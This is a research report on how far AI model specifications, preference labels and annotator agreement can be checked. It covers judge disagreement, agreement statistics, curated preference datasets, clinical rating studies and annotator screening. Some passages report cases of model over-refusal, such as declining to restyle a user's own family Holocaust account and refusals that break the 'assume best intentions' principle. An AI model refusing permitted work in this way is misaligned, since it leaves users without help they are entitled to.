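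These documents are weaker on testability. *BMMS* (2026), a study of how to measure whether models comply with written policies, observes that a developer's specification consists largely of prose about how the assistant behaves, while a statute sets out duties. In one of its samples, 10 of 18 items from a developer's specification were descriptive statements or fragments, compared with none of four from a conduct regulation. The Model Spec partly compensates with worked examples, usually a compliant and a non-compliant answer to the same prompt. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a blog post on the February 2025 edition, argues that in many of these examples the right answer is too obvious to show the boundary between compliant and non-compliant answers.

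The public text is also deliberately incomplete. OpenAI states that the text does not cover every internal policy distinction, so an outsider might check labels against a different document from the one the annotators had.

### The stress test of model specifications

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests on which a specification gives no clear answer. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that force a choice between the two values in each pair. They added versions in which the user strongly favours one value, bringing the total to more than 410,000 scenarios. In one scenario, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move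 to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI then answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and the researchers used it to score all twelve answers. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores for whichever of the two values gave the larger figure. In a subset of 300,000 scenarios, more than 70,000 showed substantial divergence across most of the models.

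Zhang and colleagues next tested answers from five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, which they chose because it was the only detailed specification then public. Three judge models, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each received the whole specification, the request and one response. Each judge reasoned about possible violations before calling the response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. By majority vote of the judges, all five OpenAI models failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, and on 5.1% of those where they disagreed strongly with one another. When five quite different answers all fail, the specification may be at fault. In some scenarios, giving the requested information broke a safety principle, while refusing broke the principle "assume best intentions".

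The judges often disagreed as well. Of 5,000 evaluated responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%, and o3 flagged 35.5%.

| Pair of judges | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.52% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.39% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.84% |

Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, which Zhang and colleagues call moderate. Pairs of judges disagreed on 32.48%, 27.61% and 23.16% of responses, but these figures understate the problem for someone who wants a single verdict. If each verdict is either "flagged" or "not flagged", the three judges were not unanimous on about 42% of responses. That is half the sum of the pairwise figures, because every split among three judges leaves exactly two of the three pairs in disagreement.

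Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the specification, not to oversights. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 passed the response because nothing in it was false, but Claude 4 Sonnet failed it as inaccurate because it left out two well-established theories. The specification requires accuracy but leaves unclear whether an omission can violate that requirement.

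Another response explained in simplified form how a bank assesses loans. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted it as educational, but o3 treated it as financial advice that lacked the necessary disclaimer. In a third case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model declined. Here the judges relied on different parts of the same document. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved of the refusal because a conscientious employee may push back, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the user was entitled to have their own material transformed.

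Better agreement would also not reveal that the specification cannot always distinguish a better response from an acceptable one. When a user asked how to build self-defence tools, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items. Some suggested safer ways to protect oneself, while others only refused. The judges passed them all, so the specification gave no basis for the choice between responses that a preference label has to record.

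These rates do not apply to ordinary requests, because every scenario was built to force a trade-off. The judges also came from three companies, and some of their disagreements may reflect their training more than the specification's wording. Still, they had the full text of an unusually detailed specification. Dong and colleagues cite a similar result from work on principles reconstructed from preference data, in which different executors of the same principles agreed only 73% of the time.

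### From "do not give harmful medical advice" to a decision rule

*SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' specifications and found that GPT-4.1 complied 79% of the time on average, but less often on some topics, including regulated advice. Such an audit needs a usable line between compliant and non-compliant advice, which "do not give harmful medical advice" doesn't provide.

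Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, describe how the technology company Cisco expands short definitions of harmful content into long ones. Each contains required elements, decision logic, notes on boundaries and worked examples, and the one for harassment runs to over 300 lines. A much shorter rule for medical advice, written here only as an illustration, could have the same parts:

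1. Does the response concern the health of a real person? If not, it passes.
2. Does it recommend doing something, not doing it, or waiting? If not, it passes.
3. Would following the recommendation create a substantially higher risk of death or lasting injury than following current clinical guidance? If so, it is a violation.
4. If only one response is a violation, choose the other. If both are, choose neither and send the pair to a clinician. If neither is, choose the more helpful one.

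| Boundary case | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A user has crushing chest pain, and the response suggests seeing a doctor next week | Violation | Advice to wait counts as a recommendation |
| A user with type 1 diabetes is ill and not eating, and the response advises stopping insulin | Violation | Stopping can be fatal |
| The same advice, followed by "I am not a doctor" | Violation | A disclaimer does not make the action safer |
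| A character in a user's novel treats a wound with whisky | Pass | No real person is involved |
| The response refuses to discuss a mild cold | Pass | It may still lose on helpfulness |

An inspector can do far more with this than with the original line. For instance, the disclaimer ruling settles a medical version of the kind of question that divided the judges over the bank loan. But the third step still needs someone with medical knowledge, and clinical guidance differs between countries. "Substantially" also has no numerical threshold, and there is no obvious source for one.

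The user's circumstances are even harder to cover in guidelines. Rest and a painkiller is reasonable advice for most headaches but dangerous for a few. The annotator sees only the conversation and must decide whether the response should have asked about other symptoms first. Similarly, a user who says a question is for a novel may be asking for themselves. A rule requiring the model to treat all such claims as true would produce bad labels, and so would a rule requiring it to treat none of them as true.

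Berlin and Swanda met the same limit. They have models from different vendors label conversations using the same definition, trace each disagreement to a passage in it, and have a person approve a repair. In the best case, the long definition reduced two models' disagreements about intent to harass from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000 conversations. Three leading models still had 191 disagreements, and an audit of a sample found that most were ambiguous. Each model could cite a passage to support its label, and a person could choose between the labels only by adding their own view of how suspicious to be of the user.

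People can also struggle to apply a long definition, even when it is precise. On a separate set of conversations, three human annotators using the full definition of non-violent crime did not all agree on the label 30% of the time, compared with 8% for three models. Some annotators assigned a conversation to a neighbouring category instead of judging it by the definition they were given.

### Do tighter rules leave out what matters?

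The medical rule counts only death and lasting injury, so a response that humiliates someone for asking about their weight does not violate it. Annotators may agree on this almost perfectly. The objection to tighter rules is that they often gain consistency by replacing what the developer cares about with a part of it that is easier to recognise.

Some evidence fits the objection. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments with an unstated premise. As the researchers revised the guidelines, chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.018 to 0.454, most sharply after they narrowed the kind of content that counted. Part of the gain could have come from removing hard cases, though the annotators may just have understood the task better.

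In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) measured both agreement and correctness. Four language models sorted conditions from the EU's AI Act and American financial guidance into those that a fixed procedure can check and those that need judgment. Rhodes then gave the models a more detailed guideline with a decision procedure, boundary rules and worked examples. They became unanimous on 71 conditions on which they had previously disagreed, but their answers on these were correct only 57.7% of the time, compared with 88.8% on the conditions where they had agreed without the more detailed guideline.

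That comparison is unfair to the guideline, since the 71 conditions were the hard ones. The models' earlier majority vote was right on 49.3% of those same conditions, so the extra detail did help. It did not help much, since calling all 71 checkable would have scored 74.6%. Rhodes also replaced the eight worked examples with eight other, equally correct ones. The models then settled a partly different set of conditions and were right on 75.9% of them. The raters were models, and a model also supplied most of the reference answers, so the exact figures may not apply to human annotators. But the result is a good reason to treat the examples in a guideline as requirements, with the same review and version control as the rules.

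OpenAI answers the case for fewer rules by arguing that what counts as "helpful and safe" depends on values, and that people can't debate where the boundaries lie if those three words are the only rule. Röttger and colleagues similarly argue that prescriptive guidelines let outsiders see and challenge the belief behind the labels. For example, someone who reads the medical rule can notice that it ignores humiliation, and can object to that. Under the vague version, some annotators would also have ignored humiliation without anyone knowing.

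The reply is a convincing argument for writing rules down, but it doesn't show that any particular rule is right. A developer would still need to validate the rule by having clinicians look for harm among the responses that passed. The developer could also ask annotators separately whether either response violates the medical rule and which one they prefer. An inspector can check whether the first answer is correct, but the second is an opinion and the developer should record it as one.

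Dong and colleagues note that vagueness can let a rule adapt to circumstances its writers did not foresee, and that people who share broad goals may accept a vague text more readily. But in two large public discussions they examined, vaguer statements did not attract wider support. OpenAI reports that its staff can often reach consensus once they write down a trade-off precisely.

More detailed guidelines cannot resolve every disagreement between annotators. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) labelled the types of argument that judges use, and three types remained ambiguous despite extensive pilot studies. Annotators rarely made clear mistakes, and there were usually good reasons for either label. An arbiter chose between the proposed labels, using the guidelines and theories of legal argument. An inspector could confirm that every disputed case reached the arbiter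 and read the reasons for each decision, but another competent arbiter might have decided some cases differently.

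## What does agreement between annotators show, and how high is it for preference data?

When a guideline leaves the choice to annotators, an inspector can still check how often they agree. Inter-annotator agreement is the usual statistic for label quality, but Jafari, Rust and colleagues note in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) that most major RLHF papers omit it from their methods sections.

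### Raw agreement and the measures that correct it

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators gave the same label. Some of this agreement happens by chance. If two annotators each picked Response A in 70% of pairs without reading the responses, they would both pick A in 49% of pairs and both pick B in 9%, so they would agree 58% of the time.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, subtracts this luck:

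κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, calculated from how often each annotator uses each label. If the two annotators in the example read the responses and agreed on 79% of pairs, kappa would be (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

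Cohen's kappa applies to two annotators. When the labels form an ordered scale, researchers often use a version with quadratic weights, which weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two labels. On a five-point preference scale, "A much better" and "B much better" are four steps apart, so that disagreement counts 16. "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" are two steps apart, so that disagreement counts 4, the same as one between "A much better" and a tie. Quadratic weighting suits preference data poorly because, once developers reduce the ratings to binary choices, a disagreement between "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" reverses the training signal.

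Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators and unordered categories. Every item needs the same number of labels, but they need not come from the same people. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It compares observed disagreement, D_o, with the disagreement expected by chance, D_e:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. The researcher can count all disagreements equally (nominal alpha) or give more weight to those between labels that are further apart on the scale (ordinal alpha).

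For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. The version most relevant here is:

ICC = variance between responses / (variance between responses + variance between raters + remaining variance)

An ICC of 0.27 means that about 27% of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the responses. The rest comes from some raters being stricter than others, and from unexplained differences. *Convergence of patient- and physician-reported outcomes in the French National Registry*, a study of a muscle disease, used a "two-way random-effects" model for a single rater so that its result would apply to other raters of the same kind. A developer who will hire more annotators has the same reason to choose this model.

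### Why the same annotators can have a kappa of 0.22 or 0.88

Suppose two annotators check 1,000 responses for safety and agree on 940. Kappa depends heavily on how many responses they consider unsafe.

| | Mostly safe responses | Balanced responses |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark as safe | 930 | 470 |
| Both mark as unsafe | 10 | 470 |
| Only the first marks as unsafe | 30 | 30 |
| Only the second marks as unsafe | 30 | 30 |
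| Raw agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 92.3% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.22 | 0.88 |

In the mostly safe set, each annotator marks 960 responses as safe and 40 as unsafe. Chance agreement is therefore 0.96² + 0.04², or 0.9232, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232), or about 0.22. In the balanced set, chance agreement is 0.5, so the same 94% agreement gives a kappa of 0.88.

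The annotators could be equally skilled in both cases. Suppose each correctly labels 97% of safe responses and 97% of unsafe ones, and their mistakes are independent. The expected counts are then within two of those in the balanced column if 500 of the 1,000 responses are truly unsafe, and within two of those in the mostly safe column if only 10 are. Kappa therefore depends on both the annotators and the mix of items, so a developer can't assume that a value measured on one dataset will hold for another.

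The low figure is useful to a safety engineer, even though statisticians call this a paradox. In the mostly safe set, each annotator marks about 40 responses as unsafe, but only about 10 of those are, so three in four "unsafe" labels are false alarms. The 94% agreement doesn't show this. If a developer publishes the four counts, readers can see both the annotators' overall agreement and their poor agreement on the rare category.

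Real datasets can be even more lopsided. In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) had five language models sort prompts into requests for working malicious code and requests for harmful knowledge. In four of their source collections, more than 99% of the prompts fell into the first category. Average agreement in those collections ranged from 85.0% to 98.9%, but Fleiss' kappa was close to zero or slightly negative. Young and Moody cite a 1990 paper by Feinstein and Cicchetti on this problem, flag the affected kappas, and report raw agreement beside them.

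This problem affects preference choices much less than it affects labels such as "contains dangerous medical advice". A developer can shuffle which response appears as A, so that each side wins about half the time, whereas most responses contain no dangerous medical advice.

The choice of sample can also raise kappa. In *UDHRBench* (2026), two annotators judged whether model answers were aligned, partially aligned or misaligned with human rights. They checked each other's work on 270 answers and made sure that at least a third were misaligned. Raw agreement was 81.9% and quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.801. Including enough misaligned answers was sensible, since a sample with hardly any would reveal little about them. But kappa could be lower on the full dataset if misaligned answers are rarer there.

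### Where the customary thresholds come from

Landis and Koch published the best-known scale for kappa in 1977. They called values from 0.2 to 0.4 fair, 0.4 to 0.6 moderate, 0.6 to 0.8 substantial, and above 0.8 almost perfect. *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment*, a study of child-care centres, points out that Landis and Koch also called these divisions completely arbitrary. Jafari and colleagues use two other sets of thresholds, Cicchetti's for the ICC and Krippendorff's for alpha, so the same number can get quite different descriptions.

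| Value | Landis and Koch (kappa) | Cicchetti (ICC) | Krippendorff (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Moderate | Fair | Questionable |
| 0.65 | Substantial | Good | Questionable |
| 0.77 | Substantial | Excellent | Acceptable |
| 0.85 | Almost perfect | Excellent | Good |

None of these thresholds, including 0.67 and 0.75, is based on the harm that a wrong label could cause, whereas the 50 cm tolerance for marking pedestrians is based on a hazard. A developer can still require a minimum, but the requirement would have to specify the statistic, the sample, how ties are treated and which labels the developer may exclude.

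A report of agreement should also cover uncertainty. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated chatbots' emotional-support replies on three qualities. Quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.80 for "Soothe", 0.69 for "Reframe" and 0.40 for "Endorse". The 95% confidence interval for "Endorse" ran from 0.04 to 0.64, which spans four of Landis and Koch's categories, from slight to substantial. That result would have met a requirement that kappa be at least 0.4, though the experts' underlying agreement could have been far lower.

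### Accuracy and consistency are separate questions

If every response really is either safe or unsafe, the number of disagreements is the minimum number of wrong labels. In the example above, one annotator must be wrong in each of the 60 disagreements, so at least 60 of the 2,000 labels (3%) are wrong. The total could be much higher, because both annotators could be wrong about any number of the 940 responses they agreed on.

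Shared mistakes raise agreement. Imagine 100 comparisons in which the more confident response is false. If two annotators each notice the error half the time, independently, they will agree on about 50. If the developer then tells both to prefer confident answers, they will agree on all 100 and be wrong every time. A longer guideline had a milder version of this effect on the language models Rhodes tested, making them unanimous but often wrong.

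Annotators may also disagree with their own earlier choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this with people who compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had originally rated one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had rated it "slightly better". With so few repeats, the true overall rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

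A rate like this limits how often different people can agree. If people's choices vary at random from one occasion to the next, two people with identical tastes will agree with each other only as often as each agrees with their own earlier choices, here 68% of the time. People with different tastes will agree less often. A developer who reports 65% agreement between annotators may be close to the maximum for that task, which only repeated judgements by the same person can reveal. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions whether inconsistent answers are preferences at all.

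The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on pairs in which participants had called one option "much better". This gives a clearer test, but it leaves out close choices, which a reward model also has to score.

### How much annotators agree about model responses

The early RLHF papers reported agreement as raw percentages. In OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In Anthropic's paper on helpful and harmless data from the same year, Anthropic researchers agreed with crowdworkers about 63% of the time. If each response had an even chance of being preferred, these rates would correspond to kappas of about 0.46 and 0.26.

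Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students relabel 720 items from Anthropic's dataset, split evenly between its helpful and harmless parts. Two students labelled each item. The students had an hour of training, but the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. In one format, they rated each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better of two responses and recorded how much better it was.

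The students' quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.43 for comparisons and 0.48 for separate ratings, so the experiment does not support developers' common assumption that comparisons are more reliable. But the format did change the labels. When Dsouza and Kovatchev converted each student's ratings into preferences, these matched the same student's direct choices only 60% of the time, about as often as two different students' direct choices matched each other (59%). After correction for chance, agreement was only somewhat higher within students (0.50) than between them (0.40).

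The difficult items also changed with the format. The amount of disagreement on an item in one format had a correlation of only 0.2 with the amount in the other. A developer who removes "ambiguous" items after one round of labelling may therefore remove items that were difficult only in that format.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also had language models label the items. The models tended to agree with each other more than the students did, which may reflect a shared bias. They matched the students only moderately on which response was better, and poorly on how much better it was. Reporting only the models' agreement would have looked better than reporting the students', but it wouldn't have shown that the models' labels were closer to what people prefer.

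HelpSteer2, an open dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, has much higher published agreement. About 1,000 American annotators rated responses on five qualities, with at least three annotators for each response (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2*). Quadratic-weighted kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 at first. The team and its vendor then clarified difficult cases in the guideline, added reviews and removed annotators who often disagreed with others. They also collected up to five ratings for a response but kept only the three that agreed most. Kappa rose to 0.706, then to 0.791 after they removed the samples on which annotators still differed widely, about another 10%. In total, they excluded about half of all annotations.

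Agreement on coherence rose too, but only from 0.169 to 0.428. Nearly all the responses were coherent, with a mean score of 3.64 out of 4, so the prevalence problem probably explains the low agreement on this rating scale.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion dataset of direct comparisons on a scale with six preference options. The raw kappa was 0.489. Keeping the three most similar annotations for each pair and dropping the 10% of pairs with a wide spread raised it to 0.843. Removing pairs whose average preference rounded to zero raised it further, to 0.878.

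These final figures are weak evidence that the annotators agreed, because the filter selects for agreement. If five people chose between A and B by tossing coins, at least three would always make the same choice. Keeping only the three most similar choices would then give a kappa of 1, even though the choices were random. The effect is weaker in the HelpSteer2 datasets because they use longer scales and often had only three or four annotators for each item, but the filter still raises the measured agreement.

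Filtering is reasonable because some of the excluded labels were probably careless, and the remaining labels may well be better for training. A reward model that NVIDIA trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two responses. The same base model scored 73.9% when trained on Anthropic's data. But an inspector who wants to know whether annotators could apply the guideline needs the agreement before filtering (0.465) as well as after (0.791), along with the number of labels removed at each step.

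The MultiPref data are less filtered. They contain 10,461 pairs of responses, each labelled by two crowdworkers and two experts, who have graduate degrees in the relevant subject according to *ResponseRank* (2025). In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) calculated a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref. They also obtained individual HelpSteer2 ratings, including those on pairs that NVIDIA had excluded for high disagreement. When they derived preferences from the difference between each annotator's two scores, kappa was 0.389. HelpSteer2 and its companion therefore have at least three defensible agreement figures from before the final filtering (0.465, 0.489 and 0.389), depending on what the annotators are supposed to agree about.

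Using experts did not eliminate disagreement in MultiPref. Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* that the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other, the two groups still gave different labels 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Across all pairs, the groups chose opposite winners between 2.5% and 29.8% of the time, depending on the rule for settling disagreements between a group's two annotators.

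Even so, the experts' and crowdworkers' labels gave the same ranking of the six models in MultiPref. Opposite errors can cancel out when a developer averages thousands of labels. Jha estimates that with ten models, changing the group of annotators would alter the ranking 86% of the time. A stable ranking of a few models is therefore poor evidence that the individual labels are reliable, and a reward model learns from individual labels. Jha expects an effect on reward-model training but did not test for one.

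| Study | Task | Raters | Quadratic-weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Choose between two responses, with strength | Two of 33 graduate students per item | 0.43 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Rate one response from 1 to 5 | The same students | 0.48 |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Rate the helpfulness of one response | At least three of about 1,000 annotators | 0.465 at first; 0.791 after filtering |
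| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference | Choose between two responses, with strength | Usually three to five annotators | 0.489 at first; 0.878 after filtering |
| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Preference derived from two ratings | Three to five annotators | 0.389 |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Choose between two responses, with strength | Two crowdworkers and two experts | 0.268 |
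| *UDHRBench* | Judge an answer against human rights | Two annotators who also wrote the questions | 0.801 |
| *What Users Cannot See* | Rate three qualities of emotional support | Two experts | 0.40 to 0.80 |

Before filtering, kappa for general preferences in these datasets is about 0.27 to 0.49. Agreement can be much higher when raters judge a single response against a narrower criterion, but the two studies with such tasks used only two raters each.

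### Two clinical studies with opposite results

Mental health is a good test of whether qualified people with a written rubric will agree, and two recent studies found very different levels of agreement. Jafari and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from four language models. Each reply answered a single invented message, and the messages covered ten kinds of risk, from suicidal thoughts to disordered eating. The psychiatrists scored the replies on eight factors from 1 to 5, after a 90-minute session discussing the scales and practising on other examples.

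The ICC ranged from 0.087 for boundaries and ethical disclaimers to 0.295 for active listening. All eight values are poor by Cicchetti's thresholds. On boundaries, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while another spread their scores across 3, 4 and 5. Jafari and colleagues attribute such differences to coherent but incompatible clinical outlooks.

They also found more disagreement about suicide and self-harm than about most other subjects, though they measured this in points on the scale rather than with the ICC. The mean absolute deviation was 0.598 for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for replies about ADHD. It was slightly higher, at 0.602, for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant but only about a seventh of a point.

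VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide, also had low agreement at first. In *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025) had 15 clinicians rate 75 simulated conversations with an early rubric and limited training. Pairs of clinicians who rated the same conversation gave different ratings 57% of the time. The team then revised the rubric and planned more training.

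Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested a revised version with six clinicians, three for each of 90 conversations. The clinicians rated five dimensions of safety as best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm or not relevant. Of 1,350 paired ratings, 229 (17%) differed. Given how often the clinicians used each category, chance would have produced disagreement in about 72% of pairs. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.1696 / 0.7221, or about 0.765, which Bentley and colleagues report as 0.77, above the minimum of 0.70 they had adopted.

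The rubric was far from the only difference between the psychiatrists' study and this one.

| | Psychiatrists' study | Revised VERA-MH study |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Three psychiatrists, chosen for their different backgrounds | Six clinicians employed by Spring Health, which developed the test |
| Material | 360 single replies | 90 conversations of up to 20 turns |
| Subject | Ten kinds of risk | Suicide risk |
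| Task | Eight scores from 1 to 5 | A form with 30 specific items, which determine the ratings |
| Preparation | One 90-minute session | Training and calibration, with feedback after each set of 30 conversations |
| Main statistic | ICC of 0.087 to 0.295 | Nominal alpha of 0.77 |

The two statistics are not directly comparable. An ICC depends on how much scores vary across responses, while nominal alpha counts every mismatch between categories equally. Jafari and colleagues also calculated alpha, which allows a closer comparison. They got 0.147 when they pooled all eight factors, so a gap remains even with alpha.

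Pooling also complicates that comparison. The average of the psychiatrists' eight separate alphas is only about 0.03. The pooled figure is higher because all three raters gave some factors higher scores than others, and this shared pattern counts as agreement. VERA-MH's 0.77 also combines five dimensions and may be higher for the same reason. Bentley and colleagues report that alpha varied between dimensions and that each dimension's alpha was less certain than the combined one.

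In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) credit the structure of the revised rubric, which breaks a broad judgement into narrow questions ordered by severity. This is plausible, but the training, the clinicians and the conversations also changed between the two VERA-MH studies, so the results can't show how much each change contributed.

One difference in the rubrics shows how a rule can produce agreement. The psychiatrist who scored boundaries strictly gave a high mark only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI. A colleague was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The VERA-MH rubric classes a failure to disclose or mention the chatbot's AI status as suboptimal. Clinicians who follow that rule will agree more often, whether or not the reminder helps anyone at risk.

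The clinicians' 229 remaining disagreements were often serious. The most common kind (27.5%) was between ratings of best practice and high potential for harm. Bentley and colleagues also had four language models apply the rubric. Each model was highly consistent over five runs, with an alpha between 0.92 and 0.98, but the models identified only 77% to 85% of the cases that most of the clinicians had rated as having high potential for harm.

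## Can screening annotators and checking their work bound the error in labels?

Annotators can agree on a label that is wrong. A developer who wants an upper limit on the share of wrong labels can select annotators who are likely to be accurate and check their work afterwards. Both practices are common in commercial labelling, but neither gives a limit without some assumption about what the correct label is.

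### How developers select annotators

Under IEC 61508, people who carry out any part of the safety lifecycle must have training, technical knowledge, experience and qualifications suited to their specific duties. The organisation must document their competence, and the requirements become stricter as the consequences of a mistake grow. If labelling counts as part of the lifecycle, someone who compares answers about medicine doses needs stronger evidence of competence than someone who compares poems.

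Labelling projects collect this evidence in several ways. A credential, such as a nursing qualification, shows what a person has studied. An entrance test compares a candidate's labels with answers the developer has already settled. In a calibration round, annotators label the same items, discuss their differences and try again before the main work starts. To continue testing annotators during the job, the developer mixes gold items with ordinary ones without telling annotators which are which.

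*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an early published procedure for selecting annotators. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model responses, and the researchers measured how often the candidates agreed with them. Candidates also responded to delicate prompts, and the researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

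The researchers looked for 75% agreement on both flagging and ranking, and an average writing score of 6. These were soft cutoffs, and the final choice was subjective, so an inspector who repeated the procedure might select different people. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that other projects have relied on "super raters" to keep feedback quality high.

The researchers' labels were the answer key for the test. In earlier work on summaries, OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. A candidate who reached 75% on rankings may therefore have matched the researchers about as well as they matched one another, though the tasks were different.

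### What a pass shows about later work

A short test lets many weak candidates pass by luck. Suppose candidates must match the developer on at least 15 of 20 items. Someone who would match on 65% of items in the long run still passes about 25% of the time, while someone who would match on 80% fails about 20% of the time. If the candidates are an even mix of the two, nearly a quarter of those who pass are the weaker ones. With 100 items and the same 75% pass mark, the weaker candidate's chance of passing falls to about 2%.

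OpenAI also hired a comparison group from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. The screened annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and the unscreened ones 77.3%. This is a reason not to treat a passed test as evidence of consistent work. It doesn't show that screening made the labels worse, because the test selected people who were good at noticing sensitive content, and annotators can agree on a wrong label.

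The guideline can also change after the test. OpenAI revised its instructions during the project. It told annotators to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Learning to apply one ranking did not show that an annotator could apply the other.

Gold items help because they test annotators on current work. If an annotator labels 50 gold items and gets 45 right, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy on such items runs from about 78% to 97%. That is enough to catch someone who clicks at random. Gold items are less informative about difficult comparisons, because a developer can only write them where the answer is settled, and those cases tend to be easy.

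A test record is also tied to an account, which may be sold. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes social media groups where people try to buy and sell accounts for AI-training platforms, including Scale AI's Outlier. The buyer of such an account also gets the seller's qualifications.

### Scale AI's work for Google

In 2025, *Inc.* magazine reported on "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI programme that supplied annotators to train Google's AI systems. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) summarises the report, which drew on internal documents and former contractors. The work required experts in relevant fields, but between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors flooded the programme with what the documents called spam: gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning generated by GPT models.

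A former queue manager, whose job was to review and approve contributors' work, told *Inc.* that clients required certain degrees but nobody verified them. The manager also recalled that the team assigning contributors once sent over 800 spammers, who then worked on every task. Some people the company had caught came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

Scale AI disputed the story. Its spokesperson Joe Osborne told *Inc.* that the article was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers" (quoted in *AI Management*, 2025).

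The two accounts are partly compatible. Internal documents that discuss spam are good evidence that spam entered the process, but not of how much reached Google. If the filters worked, the quality of the delivered labels depended on them, not on the annotators' credentials. Google could have tested the filters by drawing a random sample from each delivery and having its own experts relabel it.

The company's quality records had weaknesses too. Business Insider found that Scale AI kept project files for Google, Meta and xAI in public Google Docs (Ticong, 2025, *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*). Spreadsheets marked individual annotators as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", and other documents named people the company had banned by mistake. Anyone with the link could edit some of the files, and an inspector could give little weight to a quality record open to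 such edits. Scale AI said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing.

### Annotators who secretly use language models

The GPT-generated reasoning in the Bulba documents was an early sign of a wider problem. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, contractors on OpenAI projects told Cox (2026) that colleagues regularly lose their jobs for using AI. Some of these projects involve more than 10,000 people. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, said its contracts prohibit using AI and that it removes anyone it catches.

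An internal document tells reviewers not to use AI-detection software because it is unreliable. It tells them to look at the overall pattern of a person's work and not to reveal to that person what raised their suspicion. Landymore reports that Scale AI's supervisors, by contrast, had been told to run submissions through a detector called ZeroGPT.

Cox also interviewed a contractor who had worked for various AI companies and either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. If a tenth of annotators choose at random between two responses and the rest are right 80% of the time, average accuracy falls from 80% to 77%. It falls to 74% if that tenth instead identify the better response 80% of the time and deliberately choose the other one.

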